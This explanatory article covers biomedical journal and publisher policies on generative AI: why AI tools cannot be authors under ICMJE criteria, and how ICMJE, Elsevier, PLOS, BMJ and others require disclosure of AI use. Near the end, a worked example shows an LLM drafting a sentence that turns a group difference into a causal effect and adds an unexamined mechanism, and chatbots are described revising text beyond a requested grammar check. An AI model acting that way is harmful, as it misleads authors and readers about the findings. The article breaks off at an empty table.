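# Journal and publisher policies on generative AI authorship and disclosure in biomedical publishing

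## What is a journal's AI policy, and who writes it?

A journal's AI policy is its set of written rules on how authors, and often reviewers and editors, may use artificial intelligence. Most of these rules concern generative AI, software that produces new text, images or code in response to a prompt. The most important kind for scholarly writing is the large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and underlies tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An AI policy usually covers whether a tool can be an author, which uses authors must declare, what generated text and images they may submit, and what reviewers may do with a manuscript.

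Medical editors began writing such rules within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) issued its first recommendations on January 20, 2023. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body that advises journals on ethics and misconduct, followed on February 13. WAME had revised its recommendations by the end of May. Zielinski, Winker and colleagues (2023) explained the concern behind the revision in *Chatbots, Generative AI, and Scholarly Manuscripts*: chatbots compose answers from statistical models of language, so their answers read fluently but may contain bias, distortion, misrepresentation or plagiarism. They added that misinformation in a medical journal can harm people.

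### What authors use an LLM for

An author can use an LLM at almost any stage of a paper. The lightest use is correcting grammar. Authors can also use an LLM to translate a manuscript, turn rough notes into an introduction, summarize earlier studies, suggest references, write code for a statistical analysis, draw a diagram or draft a reply to the reviewers. *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on an August 2026 panel of statistics and medical journal editors, points out that these uses often pass through one interface and may be hard to separate after several rounds of revision.

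Most policies depend on a distinction between language editing, content generation and research use, though their labels differ. Language editing corrects or polishes text that the authors wrote, without adding content. Content generation produces passages, arguments or interpretations that enter the manuscript. Research use is use in the study itself, such as having an LLM extract data from patient records or write the analysis code. Zielinski and colleagues made nearly the same distinction in May 2023, separating simple word-processing tasks from the generation of ideas and text and from substantive research.

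The division reflects how each use can affect the research. Correcting punctuation doesn't change the science, but a generated discussion section contains interpretation that the authors may not have thought through, and an error in AI-assisted data analysis directly affects the results. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose Recommendations many medical journals follow, treats these uses differently. Its *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* describes spell-checking and grammar correction as generally acceptable but requires editors to weigh content generation in the context of the work.

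The boundaries between types of AI use are less clear than their definitions. STM, the trade association of scholarly publishers, tried to clarify them in its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), which lists nine activities with examples. Running a grammar checker over text that people mostly wrote counts as refinement, but asking a tool to expand or rewrite that text significantly counts as drafting. Translation is a separate category. An invented picture of farmers in an ancient society counts as an illustration, while a graph of the study's own dataset counts as data visualization. Tidying code so that others can read it is part of manuscript preparation, but changing what the code does is part of the research, which STM left out of its scheme. The ninth activity is presenting AI-generated content as though it were original data, a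 practice that STM had recommended prohibiting in 2023.

Publishers may classify the same use of AI differently. Suppose a researcher who writes in a second language makes a common request, asking a chatbot to make a paragraph flow better, and the chatbot reorders half the sentences. STM's first category, editing for clarity of language, might well cover this. For Elsevier, *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes basic checks of spelling, grammar and punctuation from substantive changes to sentence structure, organization or content. Under that test, the researcher has probably gone beyond a basic check.

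There is no agreed definition of "AI". STM declined to define it, noting that opinions vary on whether traditional spell-checkers or statistical software count. *AI use*, from the publisher BMJ, instead gives a broad definition that covers LLMs and any technology that uses machine learning, logical reasoning, planning or "any other similar or equivalent technologies". Read literally, this includes a lot of software that researchers used for years before ChatGPT.

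### Committees, publishers, societies and journals

No single authority governs medical journals, so the rules for any one paper may come from several layers. The top layer consists of committees that publish guidance. One of them, ICMJE, is a small working group of general medical journal editors who meet once a year and fund the work themselves. Its members are 14 journals, including The Lancet, JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine, plus the US National Library of Medicine and WAME. Its Recommendations cover the whole conduct of medical publishing, and a January 2026 update added a section on AI (ICMJE, 2026). *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, as the section is titled, says that journals should have an AI policy and make all their editors, reviewers and authors aware of it.

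ICMJE cannot make anyone comply with its Recommendations, which it writes mainly for authors who may submit to its member journals. Many other journals use them voluntarily. ICMJE encourages this in *Who Should Use the Recommendations?* but concedes that the committee "has no authority to monitor or enforce it". A journal's statement that it follows ICMJE is weak evidence that it does. ICMJE used to keep a public list of journals that said they followed the Recommendations, but stopped maintaining it in April 2025 because many of the listed journals did not adhere to them and the committee could not verify the claims.

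COPE has a somewhat firmer connection with journals, because they apply to join. As of 2024, COPE checked applicants against set criteria before admitting them. Editors can take difficult cases to COPE's Forum, where other members discuss them and offer advice, but the member makes the final decision. COPE (2023) issued a position statement on AI that is three short paragraphs long. WAME's text is also advice, which Zielinski and colleagues meant to inform editors and help them develop their own policies.

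These bodies influence one another's policies. In its statement, COPE joined WAME and the JAMA Network in a position they had already taken. WAME's recommendations quote ICMJE's authorship criteria, and WAME is a member of ICMJE. The three bodies do agree on the main principles, but more through discussion among editors than by reaching the same conclusions independently.

Guidance becomes binding when a publisher or journal makes it a condition of submission. Large publishers set policies that cover many titles. BMJ describes its approach as in line with WAME and COPE, and applies it to everyone who submits any type of content to a BMJ title. Unlike the committees, BMJ can reject content, or change it after publication, if it finds the authors' declaration of AI use inadequate or objects to how they used the tool.

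Societies and individual journals then add to the publisher's policy or depart from it. The American Association for Thoracic Surgery (AATS), whose journals Elsevier publishes, added to Elsevier's policy. A 2024 version of its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Peer Review Process* told reviewers that AATS journals follow Elsevier's rules, then stated the main prohibitions. Elsevier has since rewritten those rules, so a society that restates them has to keep its own page current. Policies can also differ between journals from the same publisher. *Authorship and contributorship*, from the publisher BMJ, notes one point on which its journal The BMJ has a different policy from the company's other journals.

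It can be hard for outsiders to tell who wrote a journal's AI policy. *Statistics in Medicine*, a biomedical statistics journal, does not allow generative AI to be an author and holds the human authors responsible for the work. At the August 2026 panel, its co-editor-in-chief Paul Albert explained that the journal follows the policy of its publisher, Wiley, and that the same policy extends to other Wiley journals. Identical rules at two Wiley journals may therefore reflect a single decision by the publisher. Other editors on the panel described different arrangements. According to Yan and colleagues, *The American Statistician* worked under requirements of the American Statistical Association, the *Journal of Data Science* had its own policy, and the *Annals of Statistics* had no AI-specific policy and relied on its general standards for authorship, integrity and confidentiality.

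The same policies usually bar peer reviewers, the outside experts who assess a paper before publication, from uploading the manuscript to outside AI tools. A submitted manuscript is the authors' private property, and ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process* warns that disclosing its details early may harm them. Zielinski and colleagues cautioned in 2023 that chatbots can retain what users type and may draw on it in later answers, which is why Albert compared an upload to handing the paper to a colleague whom the journal never approved. Another concern is that a generated report would replace the expertise for which the editor chose the reviewer. The bans vary in strictness. Since January 2026, ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers* has told reviewers to follow the journal's AI policy or ask permission first, and it rules out uploads where confidentiality is uncertain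 unless the journal explicitly allows them. Elsevier is stricter, and Panda's *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (2026) explains that reviewers may use a private tool, meaning one that does not retain, reuse, share or learn from the input, to polish a report they have written themselves, but may not paste any part of the manuscript into it.

### The four authorship criteria

Rules on AI authorship rest on an older definition of who counts as an author. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four criteria, and a person must meet all of them:

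1. The person made "substantial contributions" to conceiving or designing the work, or to acquiring, analyzing or interpreting its data.
2. The person drafted the work or reviewed it critically "for important intellectual content".
3. The person gave final approval of the version for publication.
4. The person agreed "to be accountable for all aspects of the work", which means making sure that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about the accuracy or integrity of any part.

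Under the fourth criterion, each author should know which co-authors are responsible for which parts of the work and have confidence in the integrity of their contributions. Authors need not have done every part themselves, so a statistician need not be able to repeat the surgery. ICMJE, COPE and WAME exclude AI tools from authorship chiefly because this criterion requires authors to answer for the work, a duty called accountability.

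The criteria also protect people from exclusion. Everyone who meets all four should be on the author list, and anyone who meets the first should have the chance to take part in drafting, review and final approval. A senior researcher may not, for example, keep a junior colleague off the list by never showing them the draft. The authors apply the criteria as a group. Editors do not arbitrate, and if the group cannot agree, ICMJE refers the dispute to the institution where the work took place.

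### Where statements go, and how journals amend the record

People who helped but don't meet all four authorship criteria belong in the acknowledgments, a short passage, usually near the end of a paper, that names them and says what they did. Raising funds, general supervision, language editing and proofreading do not make someone an author. Because a name in the acknowledgments may suggest that the person endorses the findings, ICMJE advises editors to require written permission from everyone named there. Journals used the acknowledgments to credit paid writers and language editors long before ChatGPT, and ICMJE now says to report AI writing assistance there too.

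The Methods section explains how and why the researchers did the study as they did. ICMJE's *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal* asks for enough detail that others with access to the data could reproduce the results. Authors name their equipment, drugs and statistical software in this section, so AI used in conducting the study belongs there too.

Authors send a cover letter to the journal's editor with their manuscript. According to ICMJE's *Sending the Manuscript to the Journal*, the letter, or an equivalent submission form, covers overlapping publications, conflicts of interest and any concerns that an institution or regulator has raised about the research. Readers normally never see the letter, so a statement about AI there informs only the editor, whereas one in the acknowledgments or Methods also reaches readers.

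After publication, a journal can correct an article, retract it or publish an expression of concern. ICMJE's *Corrections and Version Control* reserves corrections for errors of fact; matters of debate belong in letters or new papers. To correct an article, the journal publishes a notice that details the change, posts a new version and archives the old one. A retraction, which is more serious, withdraws the findings from the reliable literature, though the article usually stays online with a notice attached. A journal may retract an article when errors are serious enough to invalidate the results and conclusions. Council of Science Editors' *Correcting the Literature* also lists scientific misconduct, duplicate publication and research that others cannot reproduce among the grounds. If the error was honest and the underlying science appears valid, the journal can retract the paper and republish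 a corrected version after further review. Editors who have serious doubts but have not reached a conclusion can publish an expression of concern to warn readers in the meantime.

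## Why can an AI tool not be an author?

Editors took up this question because several papers had already named a chatbot as an author. In January 2023, the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker reported at least four cases among published articles and preprints (manuscripts posted online before peer review) in *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers*. A December 2022 medRxiv preprint about using ChatGPT in medical education listed ChatGPT among its 12 authors. An editorial in *Nurse Education in Practice* listed it as co-author with Siobhan O'Connor, a health-technology researcher. Alex Zhavoronkov, chief executive of the drug-discovery company Insilico Medicine, named it as his co-author on an article in *Oncoscience*. In the fourth case, which predated ChatGPT, the neurobiologist Almira Osmanovic Thunström posted a preprint in June 2022 that listed GPT-3, an earlier model, as an author.

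Some of these bylines were deliberate and at least one was a mistake. Roger Watson, the editor of *Nurse Education in Practice*, said the credit was missed because editorials go through a different management system from research papers. Osmanovic Thunström said that one journal rejected her paper after review and a second accepted it with GPT-3 as an author. According to Social Science Space, a paper that GPT-3 wrote about itself was difficult to submit because it was hard to give a telephone number and email address for GPT-3, and the model had to be asked whether it had any conflicts of interest.

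ChatGPT was later removed from two of the bylines. According to slides from the American Medical Association's *AI in Scholarly Publishing* (2024), the medical education paper appeared in a journal on February 9, 2023 without ChatGPT as an author, and the nursing journal corrected its editorial.

### The first statements, January and February 2023

On January 20, 2023, WAME said that chatbots fail ICMJE's authorship criteria, particularly final approval and accountability. Zielinski and colleagues kept that reasoning when they revised the statement in May.

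In an editorial in its January 26 issue, Nature announced that neither it nor any other Springer Nature journal would accept an LLM as a credited author. The reason it gave was that authorship "carries with it accountability for the work" and AI tools cannot take on that responsibility.

H. Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the Science journals, announced in a Science editorial on January 27, 2023, that an AI program could not be an author and that the journals would treat a violation as scientific misconduct. Authors already signed a license certifying that their work was original, and Thorp considered text from ChatGPT to be plagiarized from ChatGPT. Authors also certified that they themselves were accountable for the research. The editorial banned all generated text as well.

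JAMA also changed its instructions to authors that month. *Brave New World*, from the American Medical Writers Association (AMWA), reproduces the new wording, under which AI, language models and similar technologies "do not qualify for authorship" and people who use them must take responsibility for the integrity of the output. JAMA's accompanying editorial quoted Nature's argument about accountability.

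COPE issued its statement on February 13. Like the others, COPE reasoned that a tool cannot take responsibility for submitted work, and it added that AI tools are not legal entities.

Within 25 days, five influential bodies had arrived at the same rule. It met little resistance, perhaps because authors lost so little by it. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT* (2023) suggested that at least some of the bylines were experiments to test the limits of authorship, and said that few researchers are eager to share credit with colleagues, let alone a chatbot. It complained that publishers had answered a question few people were asking, when the more important one was whether and how authors could use these tools in their writing.

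### An LLM against the four criteria

ICMJE wrote its authorship criteria for people, so applying them to software takes some interpretation. Under a functional reading, a tool meets a criterion if it produced the kind of work the criterion describes, whether or not it understood the work or meant anything by it.

On that reading, an LLM could meet the first criterion, a substantial contribution to the research. Matt Hodgkinson, a research-integrity manager at the UK Research Integrity Office, told Stokel-Walker in January 2023 that a significant scholarly contribution might be possible with tools such as ChatGPT. The case is much stronger now. Yan and colleagues report that at the August 2026 panel of journal editors at the Joint Statistical Meetings, the statistician Lan Wang described systems that can take a dataset, formulate research ideas and draft much of a manuscript. A person who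 did all that would have contributed to the conception and analysis. Most everyday uses fall far short of this. An LLM that only corrected the grammar would not qualify, just as a human language editor would not.

The second criterion is the easiest for an LLM to meet, because it requires either drafting the work or reviewing it critically, and LLMs are good at drafting. Whether an LLM can review a paper critically is more debatable, but drafting alone would satisfy the criterion.

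Everyone on the byline has to approve the final text, and a human co-author's approval means something because that person can refuse. An LLM can generate the words "I approve this version," but if it refuses, the user can reword the request or open a new conversation until it agrees. Hodgkinson similarly argued that a co-author must have the capacity to agree to be one.

The fourth criterion, accountability, is the main reason an AI tool cannot be an author. It creates duties that last long after publication. ICMJE expects the corresponding author, who handles communication with the journal, to remain available to answer critiques and requests for data or further information.

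In a joint statement, *Editors' statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies* (Kaebnick, Magnus and colleagues, 2023), editors of bioethics and humanities journals concede that generative AI may be able to explain how an article came about, which is one aspect of accountability. But they think it lacks moral responsibility, which only persons can have. Hodgkinson also thought that the idea of AI co-authorship "really hits a roadblock" over responsibility.

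ICMJE requires authors to meet all four of its criteria, so an LLM that fails one cannot be an author, however much it contributed. The committee's protection against unfair exclusion covers only people.

### Conflicts of interest, copyright and consent

The legal arguments concern the paperwork that every author completes. Authors declare their conflicts of interest, such as payments from a company whose drug they tested. COPE objects that an AI tool cannot declare whether it has such conflicts because it is not a legal entity. Zielinski and colleagues add that it has no legal standing to sign a conflict-of-interest statement and no affiliation independent of its developer.

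Authors also license or transfer copyright so that the journal can publish the article. COPE notes that an AI tool cannot manage such agreements, and the Council of Science Editors states, in guidance reproduced in Duke University Libraries' *Council of Science Editors (CSE) Citation Style Guide*, that AI tools cannot hold or transfer copyright. Preprint servers have the same problem. Steinn Sigurdsson, the scientific director of one physical-sciences server, told Stokel-Walker that a program cannot consent to the terms of use or grant the right to distribute the content.

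These arguments accurately describe current law, but they depend on it, and a legislature could in principle change it. Zielinski and colleagues acknowledge that an author's legal status differs between countries, and say only that an author must be a legal person "under most jurisdictions".

Legal personality alone would not qualify an AI tool for authorship. When a large research collaboration publishes under a group name, ICMJE still requires it to identify the individual members who take credit and responsibility as authors. If an organization's name cannot replace the names of accountable people, it is hard to see why an AI tool's name should, even if the tool had legal rights. The legal points are therefore best used as practical support for the accountability argument, which does not depend on them.

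### Why ICMJE also bars citing AI as an author

ICMJE's rule against AI authorship covers reference lists as well as bylines. In its January 2026 section on AI, ICMJE tells authors not to "list or cite" AI as an author, and its *Use of AI by Authors* adds that referencing AI-generated material as the primary source is unacceptable.

A reference lets a reader who doubts a claim look up the cited work, check it, and find out who is responsible for it. A chatbot's answer allows none of this. ICMJE also warns that AI tools may use sources, including copyrighted material, without proper attribution, so citing a chatbot may credit it for other people's work. A researcher who reads in an LLM's answer that a drug lowers blood pressure by a certain amount needs to find, read and cite the trial that measured it.

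Authors still have to disclose the tool, but in the text of the paper. The *AMA Manual of Style*, as quoted in Butler University's *AMA Style Citation Guide*, places descriptions of LLM use in the running text rather than the reference list, and compares this to how authors report statistical software. The Council of Science Editors recommends treating AI output as a personal communication, like an email from a colleague, which authors also mention only in the text. In early 2023 editors used the word "cite" more loosely. Thorp told Stokel-Walker that using AI-generated text "without proper citation" could count as plagiarism. He shared ICMJE's aim of openness, although his wording seems to contradict its advice.

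Some journals also tell authors not to cite work that lists AI as an author. The *Philippine Journal of Otolaryngology Head and Neck Surgery* does so in its policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, "for the same reasons" that AI cannot be an author. The rule covers published articles with human co-authors, such as Zhavoronkov's in *Oncoscience*. Read literally, it would stop a historian writing about papers with ChatGPT bylines from citing those papers. Stokel-Walker's news story would break the rule because its reference list includes earlier papers that name ChatGPT and GPT as authors.

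### Does the accountability argument hold?

Human authors often cannot vouch for a whole paper either. In a large clinical trial, a cardiologist may be unable to check the genetic sequencing. ICMJE accepts this if authors have confidence in their co-authors' work. A team might then object that it has just as much confidence in a well-tested AI system.

I think the comparison fails because the geneticist not only has the cardiologist's confidence but has also agreed to take responsibility for the sequencing and answer questions about it.

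An AI tool cannot meet even Hodgkinson's weaker standard, under which a co-author is accountable only for the part they contributed to, because it cannot be held accountable. A human author must therefore take responsibility for any part an AI system produced, which is why ICMJE holds humans responsible for any submitted material that involved AI.

Requiring a human author ensures that somebody is answerable for the work, but it doesn't ensure that the person understands it well enough to answer well. Paul Albert of *Statistics in Medicine* told the 2026 panel about postdoctoral researchers who brought him plausible material from generative AI and could not explain it when he questioned them. Wang had seen the same with doctoral students.

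Kaebnick and colleagues raise a more philosophical objection to their own position. If generative AI could eventually write papers as well as people do, denying it authorship because authors must be full members of the moral community might look like settling the matter "by sheer stipulation". They reply that their journals exist partly to foster a community of people who think responsibly about ethical issues in health care and biology, not merely to generate publishable papers. That is a good reason for a bioethics journal, but it is less persuasive for a journal of clinical trials, whose readers mostly want reliable results. A stronger reason there is the practical need for someone to answer questions about the data.

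The hardest objection concerns credit. Authorship tells readers who is responsible for a paper, but it also rewards people for the work, and ICMJE notes that it has academic, social and financial implications. When people do most of the thinking, those responsible for the paper also deserve the credit. If an AI system chose the hypothesis, ran the analysis and wrote the draft, a byline of human names would still show who is responsible, but it would credit them with work they did not do. The ICMJE criteria, if read strictly, might even leave such a paper with no eligible author, because they require a substantial contribution as well as responsibility.

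One reply is that authorship was never mainly about producing text. Richard Sever, a co-founder of medRxiv, distinguished the formal role of a scholarly author from the general sense of an author as someone who writes a document. An article in American Scientist (2024) develops a similar view, in which responsible authorship is less about writing a paper than about "authorizing" it as a fair representation of the evidence. On this account, people who check the evidence and vouch for the paper are its authors in the sense that matters. But hiring and promotion committees also use bylines to judge what a researcher can do, and authorizing a paper is a different achievement from having the idea for it.

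Detailed contribution statements offer a more practical answer. ICMJE strongly encourages editors to develop policies for publishing what each person did, because a byline does not show it. These statements could also record that a model generated the hypothesis and first draft, while one author designed the validation and another checked the code. The people on the byline would remain responsible, and readers could see who or what did each part of the work.

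Such statements have limits. ICMJE acknowledges that they leave open how much contribution, and of what quality, should qualify someone for authorship. MEDLINE, the US index of medical literature, takes its author names from the byline, not from these statements. The statements also depend on authors knowing who did what. Mark Glickman, who moderated the 2026 panel, observed that after repeated exchanges with a model, even an honest author may struggle to separate their own reasoning from the model's help.

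An audience member asked the panel what should happen if a powerful AI system produces correct and creative research but cannot be named as a co-author. Wang distinguished intellectual contribution from the ability to approve a submission and accept responsibility for it. She and Minge Xie, a former editor of *The American Statistician*, acknowledged that generative AI may eventually supply a major share of the intellectual product, which current authorship rules cannot accommodate. Participants favored detailed disclosure of contributions, and Albert wanted authors to separate human from AI contributions whenever the AI's assistance was intellectual. According to Yan and colleagues, this still left questions of credit, ownership and liability unresolved for papers in which the human contribution is comparatively small.

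Later in the session, Jun Yan supported an experimental journal with no restrictions on generative AI. The discussion suggested that such a journal might work more as a system of curation than of authorship, with editors mainly asking whether a result adds to knowledge. It would still need rules on credit and responsibility.

### A conference that required AI authors

Researchers at Stanford University held a conference that required an AI system as the primary author of every paper. The Open Conference of AI Agents for Science, or Agents4Science, took place online on October 22, 2025. AI agents are systems that pair an LLM with other tools or databases to carry out multi-step tasks. The organizers explained in *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (Agents4Science, 2025) that they required AI authorship because almost all journals and conferences prohibit it, and existing norms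 encourage researchers to "hide or minimize AI's contributions". They described the event as a "relatively safe sandbox" (quoted in Science Media Centre, 2025).

Agents4Science was open to submissions from any area of science and let researchers use any model. AI agents had to do most of the research and writing, so papers that relied substantially on human laboratory experiments were out of scope. AI agents also did the first round of peer review, and human reviewers then assessed the top submissions. The conference accepted 48 of 314 papers, about 15%, according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science* (2025). Each paper had to detail how people and AI had collaborated at every stage of the research and writing. The organizers then released every submission, accepted or not, and Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* (2025) gives the reviews, the scores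 from AI and human reviewers, and a score for how autonomously the AI had worked.

The conference showed that researchers will list an AI system as first author and describe its share of the work when the rules require both. It is weaker evidence that bans on AI authorship lead researchers to hide their use of AI. The conference had no comparison group that faced the same disclosure requirements without the AI byline, and people who chose to enter had little reason to hide their use of AI. A journal could ask for the same stage-by-stage account while allowing only human authors.

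The event also did little to test an AI author's accountability. To keep things simple, the organizers left out the stage where authors answer reviewers and revise their papers, which is when journal editors first learn whether authors can defend their work. People also still represented the research publicly. In its program, Agents4Science (2025) invited the winners of three best-paper awards to present live and listed four people under the title of one winning paper, a simulation of job marketplaces.

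## What must authors disclose, and where?

Human authors are responsible for everything in a paper, so editors want to know which parts AI generated. Medical journals ask authors to name the AI tool they used and its purpose in a disclosure statement. ICMJE wrote its first rule on these statements in May 2023 and expanded it in January 2024 and January 2026. Publishers have added their own rules, which differ most on how much AI help with language authors can use without disclosing it.

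### ICMJE's rule from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, the ICMJE added a section to its Recommendations on how authors should and should not acknowledge work done with AI, according to the European Medical Writers Association's *ICMJE Recommendations Update (May 2023)* (2023). American Nurse reported that, under the new section, journals should require authors to disclose whether they used AI-assisted technologies to produce the work, and authors who did should describe how in both the cover letter and the manuscript.

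The same update changed "revising" the work critically to "reviewing" it in the second authorship criterion. ICMJE explained that some authors thought "revising" required them to make changes even if they agreed with the text. An author who critically reviews an AI-generated draft and finds nothing to change can therefore still meet the criterion, though ICMJE probably didn't intend this. Readers can tell little from a byline about who or what wrote the text, so they depend on the disclosure statement for that information.

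In January 2024, ICMJE specified that authors should report AI writing assistance in the acknowledgments and describe in the Methods any AI used to help collect data or generate figures, according to The Publication Plan's *ICMJE recommendations update 2024* (2024).

The January 2026 update to the ICMJE Recommendations gave AI its own section, Section V, which sets out duties for authors, reviewers and editors. Its general principle is that anyone who uses AI at any stage, including manuscript preparation and editing, should disclose "which tool was used, and for what purpose". The section keeps the earlier requirements that authors tell the journal at submission whether they used tools such as LLMs, chatbots or image creators and, if so, describe the use in both the cover letter and the appropriate section of the work.

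Section V does not explicitly exempt small corrections from disclosure. ICMJE tells editors that spell-checking and grammar correction are generally acceptable, but an acceptable use can still require disclosure. Journals that follow ICMJE have to decide for themselves whether authors must disclose these corrections.

In Section V, ICMJE also warns that if authors do not disclose their use of AI, the journal may need to correct the record, and editors may in some cases treat the omission as misconduct. ICMJE refers readers to its sections on corrections and on scientific misconduct, and ICMJE (2026) announced that the misconduct section was revised in the same update. The warning lets editors treat an author who forgot to mention a grammar tool very differently from one who hid that a chatbot wrote the discussion.

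### What the publishers require

Publishers' rules differ on which uses of AI authors must disclose, where the statement goes, how much detail it needs, and which requirements apply when AI was part of the research.

Elsevier's rules are the most detailed of those compared here. The publisher updated *Generative AI policies for journals* in June 2026, and Zhang summarized the changes for authors on August 18. Authors must add a separate declaration of AI use immediately before the references, and this declaration appears in the published article. Basic language checks don't need one, but substantive changes to sentence structure, organization or content do.

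Elsevier's policy also covers cases that shorter policies leave open. Authors need not declare AI features in specialist assistive technology for disabled people if they use them only for accessibility. They also need not declare an ordinary reference manager, but they must declare AI that selects, collates, generates or edits references. The use of AI to write analysis code belongs in the Methods, while the use of AI only to format code for presentation belongs in the declaration.

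PLOS, a nonprofit publisher of open-access journals, rewrote its AI policy during 2026. According to PLOS's *Research integrity and publication ethics*, the new version combines the rules for authors, reviewers and editors and clarifies what authors must disclose. Routledge (2026) presented the changes to the journal's readers on December 2 in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*. Manusights' *PLOS Medicine AI policy*, a commercial guide for authors, says that authors must disclose AI use that generates or revises content but need not disclose language improvements such as spelling and grammar. Another company's summary, Enago's *PLOS AI Guidelines*, says the disclosure belongs in a dedicated section of the Methods, or in the acknowledgments if the article has no Methods, but the summary is undated and may predate the 2026 rewrite.

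BMJ's policy is undated, but Manusights' *BMJ AI policy* describes the text as it stood on October 8, 2026. Authors must acknowledge AI use in the article's contributor section and, if the use was part of the research, describe it more fully in the Methods. They must name the technology and say why they used it and what it did. BMJ states no exemption for grammar, and its definition of AI is broad enough to cover a grammar checker.

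BMJ's rule is also unusual in expecting authors to disclose AI use in their other work connected with the submission, and even in key sources they cite, "to the best of the authors' knowledge". Authors can usually know how AI was used in someone else's paper only if that paper disclosed it, so this part of the rule depends on how well other authors disclose their AI use.

| Rule | Threshold | Place and detail | Research use |
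|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE, January 2026 | Any AI-assisted technology used to produce the work; no stated exemption | Cover letter, and acknowledgments for writing help; tool, purpose and how authors used it | Methods |
| Elsevier, June 2026 | Substantive changes to sentence structure or organization; basic spelling, grammar and punctuation checks exempt | Separate declaration before the references; tool, purpose and extent of oversight | Methods, in reproducible detail, with version and developer |
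| PLOS, 2026 | AI that generates or revises content; language improvements such as spelling and grammar exempt | Dedicated section of the Methods, or acknowledgments if the article has no Methods | The same section of the Methods |
| BMJ, October 2026 | Any AI technology; no stated exemption | Contributor section; tool, reason and task | Fuller description in the Methods |

Wiley's threshold for disclosure resembles Elsevier's. Yan and colleagues reported after their August 2026 panel that Wiley requires authors to disclose generative AI that substantially edits, develops or translates any part of a manuscript, but exempts basic help with spelling and grammar. Wiley published broader guidelines for researchers in October 2025. UKSG's *New Wiley guidelines for researchers on responsible AI use* reports that these guidelines treat disclosure as routine and oppose automatically rejecting manuscripts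 for AI use.

Oxford University Press updated its rules on September 10, 2026, the same day Springer Nature published its own framework. Heaton (2026), in *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*, says Oxford expects authors to be transparent about "any significant use of AI tools". Research Information's *Oxford updates AI disclosure guidelines for academic authors* (2026) adds that authors should explain how the tools contributed. The rule covers books as well as journal articles.

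Oxford's earlier rule was more specific. According to Enago's *Oxford University Press AI Guidelines*, as of April 1, 2026, authors could use AI to check grammar, spelling and syntax without filling in a declaration form. For other uses, they had to submit a statement with the manuscript that identified the tool and version, said where and how they used it, justified the use and described how they checked the output.

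The rules agree more closely on the use of AI in research. Elsevier asks for enough detail to reproduce that use, as ICMJE does for methods in general. Some journals ask for more. The *Philippine Journal of Otolaryngology Head and Neck Surgery* asks authors who used AI for analysis, reporting results or coding to say so in both the abstract and the Methods, and to provide the full prompt, the time and date of the query, and the tool's version.

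### Where grammar checking ends

The hardest distinction to draw is between correcting a text and changing it. JAMA's guideline, for example, requires disclosure when authors use AI to "create, review, revise, or edit" content but exempts checks of grammar, spelling and the like. Shigeki Matsubara, a Japanese obstetrician, examined the distinction from an author's point of view in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* (2026). He gave a chatbot both kinds of instruction and found the results nearly identical. The comparison was informal, and he published no texts or counts from it. But the result is plausible, since chatbots asked to check a paragraph often paraphrase sentences that were already correct.

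Matsubara also describes how an author may ask a chatbot only for a grammar check, then accept its offer to improve "clarity and flow". The chatbot may end up revising much of the text while the author still thinks it is only proofreading. Matsubara thinks less experienced writers and those writing in a second language are the least likely to refuse such offers.

An author who revises a manuscript with a chatbot over many rounds may lose track of whose wording survived and come to feel that all of it is their own. Matsubara, who revises a manuscript about 20 times, compares this to a childhood story that someone has heard so often that they seem to remember the event. Such an author could fail to disclose the chatbot's contribution without meaning to deceive anyone.

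A threshold works better if it depends on what the tool changed, as Elsevier's does, rather than what the author asked for. Under Elsevier's rule, an author who requested a grammar check and received reordered sentences has to declare it, and can find out by comparing the two versions. Under a rule that exempts "checking grammar", the same author could honestly say they had asked for nothing more. Elsevier's test still leaves authors to decide which changes are substantive. Oxford's April exemption shows how fine the distinctions can become, because it covered syntax, meaning sentence structure, while Elsevier wants authors to declare substantive changes to sentence structure.

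Translation doesn't fit either category. The author supplies the ideas and their order, as in language editing, but the tool chooses every word. Elsevier and Wiley require disclosure, and Elsevier also asks that someone who knows both languages and the science check the translation. In its summary, Enago found no specific rule at PLOS, which left authors with the general rule on AI contributions. Outside medicine, the *Journal of Science Communication*'s *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* groups translation with spelling and grammar and exempts all three as routine editing.

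Elsevier's position seems better for medical papers. A translator can turn "may reduce" into "reduces", and an author who needed the translation may not notice. With disclosure, the editor at least knows that this kind of error is possible. The burden falls mainly on researchers who don't write in English, who will have to make declarations more often than their English-speaking colleagues even though their work is just as much their own.

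Another approach is to require a statement from everyone. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) announced on November 16 that the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* (JCI) and its sister journal *JCI Insight* now publish an explicit AI disclosure statement in every paper. Authors must say which tools they used and for which tasks. Without a statement, readers can't tell whether the authors used no AI or just didn't mention it. Requiring one from everyone removes that ambiguity but doesn't settle what counts as AI use. In their own statement, the editors report that one of them "used Google searches, which provide AI overviews". If every author followed that example, nearly every paper would declare AI use, and readers would have to look at the details to find the uses that matter.

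### One paragraph under six rules

Suppose a researcher has studied whether home visits by nurses keep patients with heart failure out of the hospital, and writes:

> The readmission rate was lower in the intervention group (18%) than in the control group (27%), but this may be because the intervention patients were younger.

An LLM that only corrects the grammar might return:

> Readmissions were lower in the intervention group (18%) than in the control group (27%), but the intervention patients were younger, which may explain the difference.

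Asked to make the sentence read better, it might restructure it:

> Patients in the intervention group were younger, which may explain why fewer of them were readmitted (18%, against 27% in the control group).

If the researcher gives it only the two percentages and asks for a sentence for the discussion, it might produce:

> Home visits reduced readmissions by a third, probably because nurses detected fluid retention early.

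The arithmetic in the last version is right, but the LLM has presented a difference between groups as an effect of the visits and added a mechanism that the study may never have examined. The caution about age is also missing, because the researcher never supplied it. The restructured version keeps all the facts but gives the age difference more prominence, which an author might or might not want.

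| Rule | Corrected | Restructured | Drafted |
|---|---|---|---|
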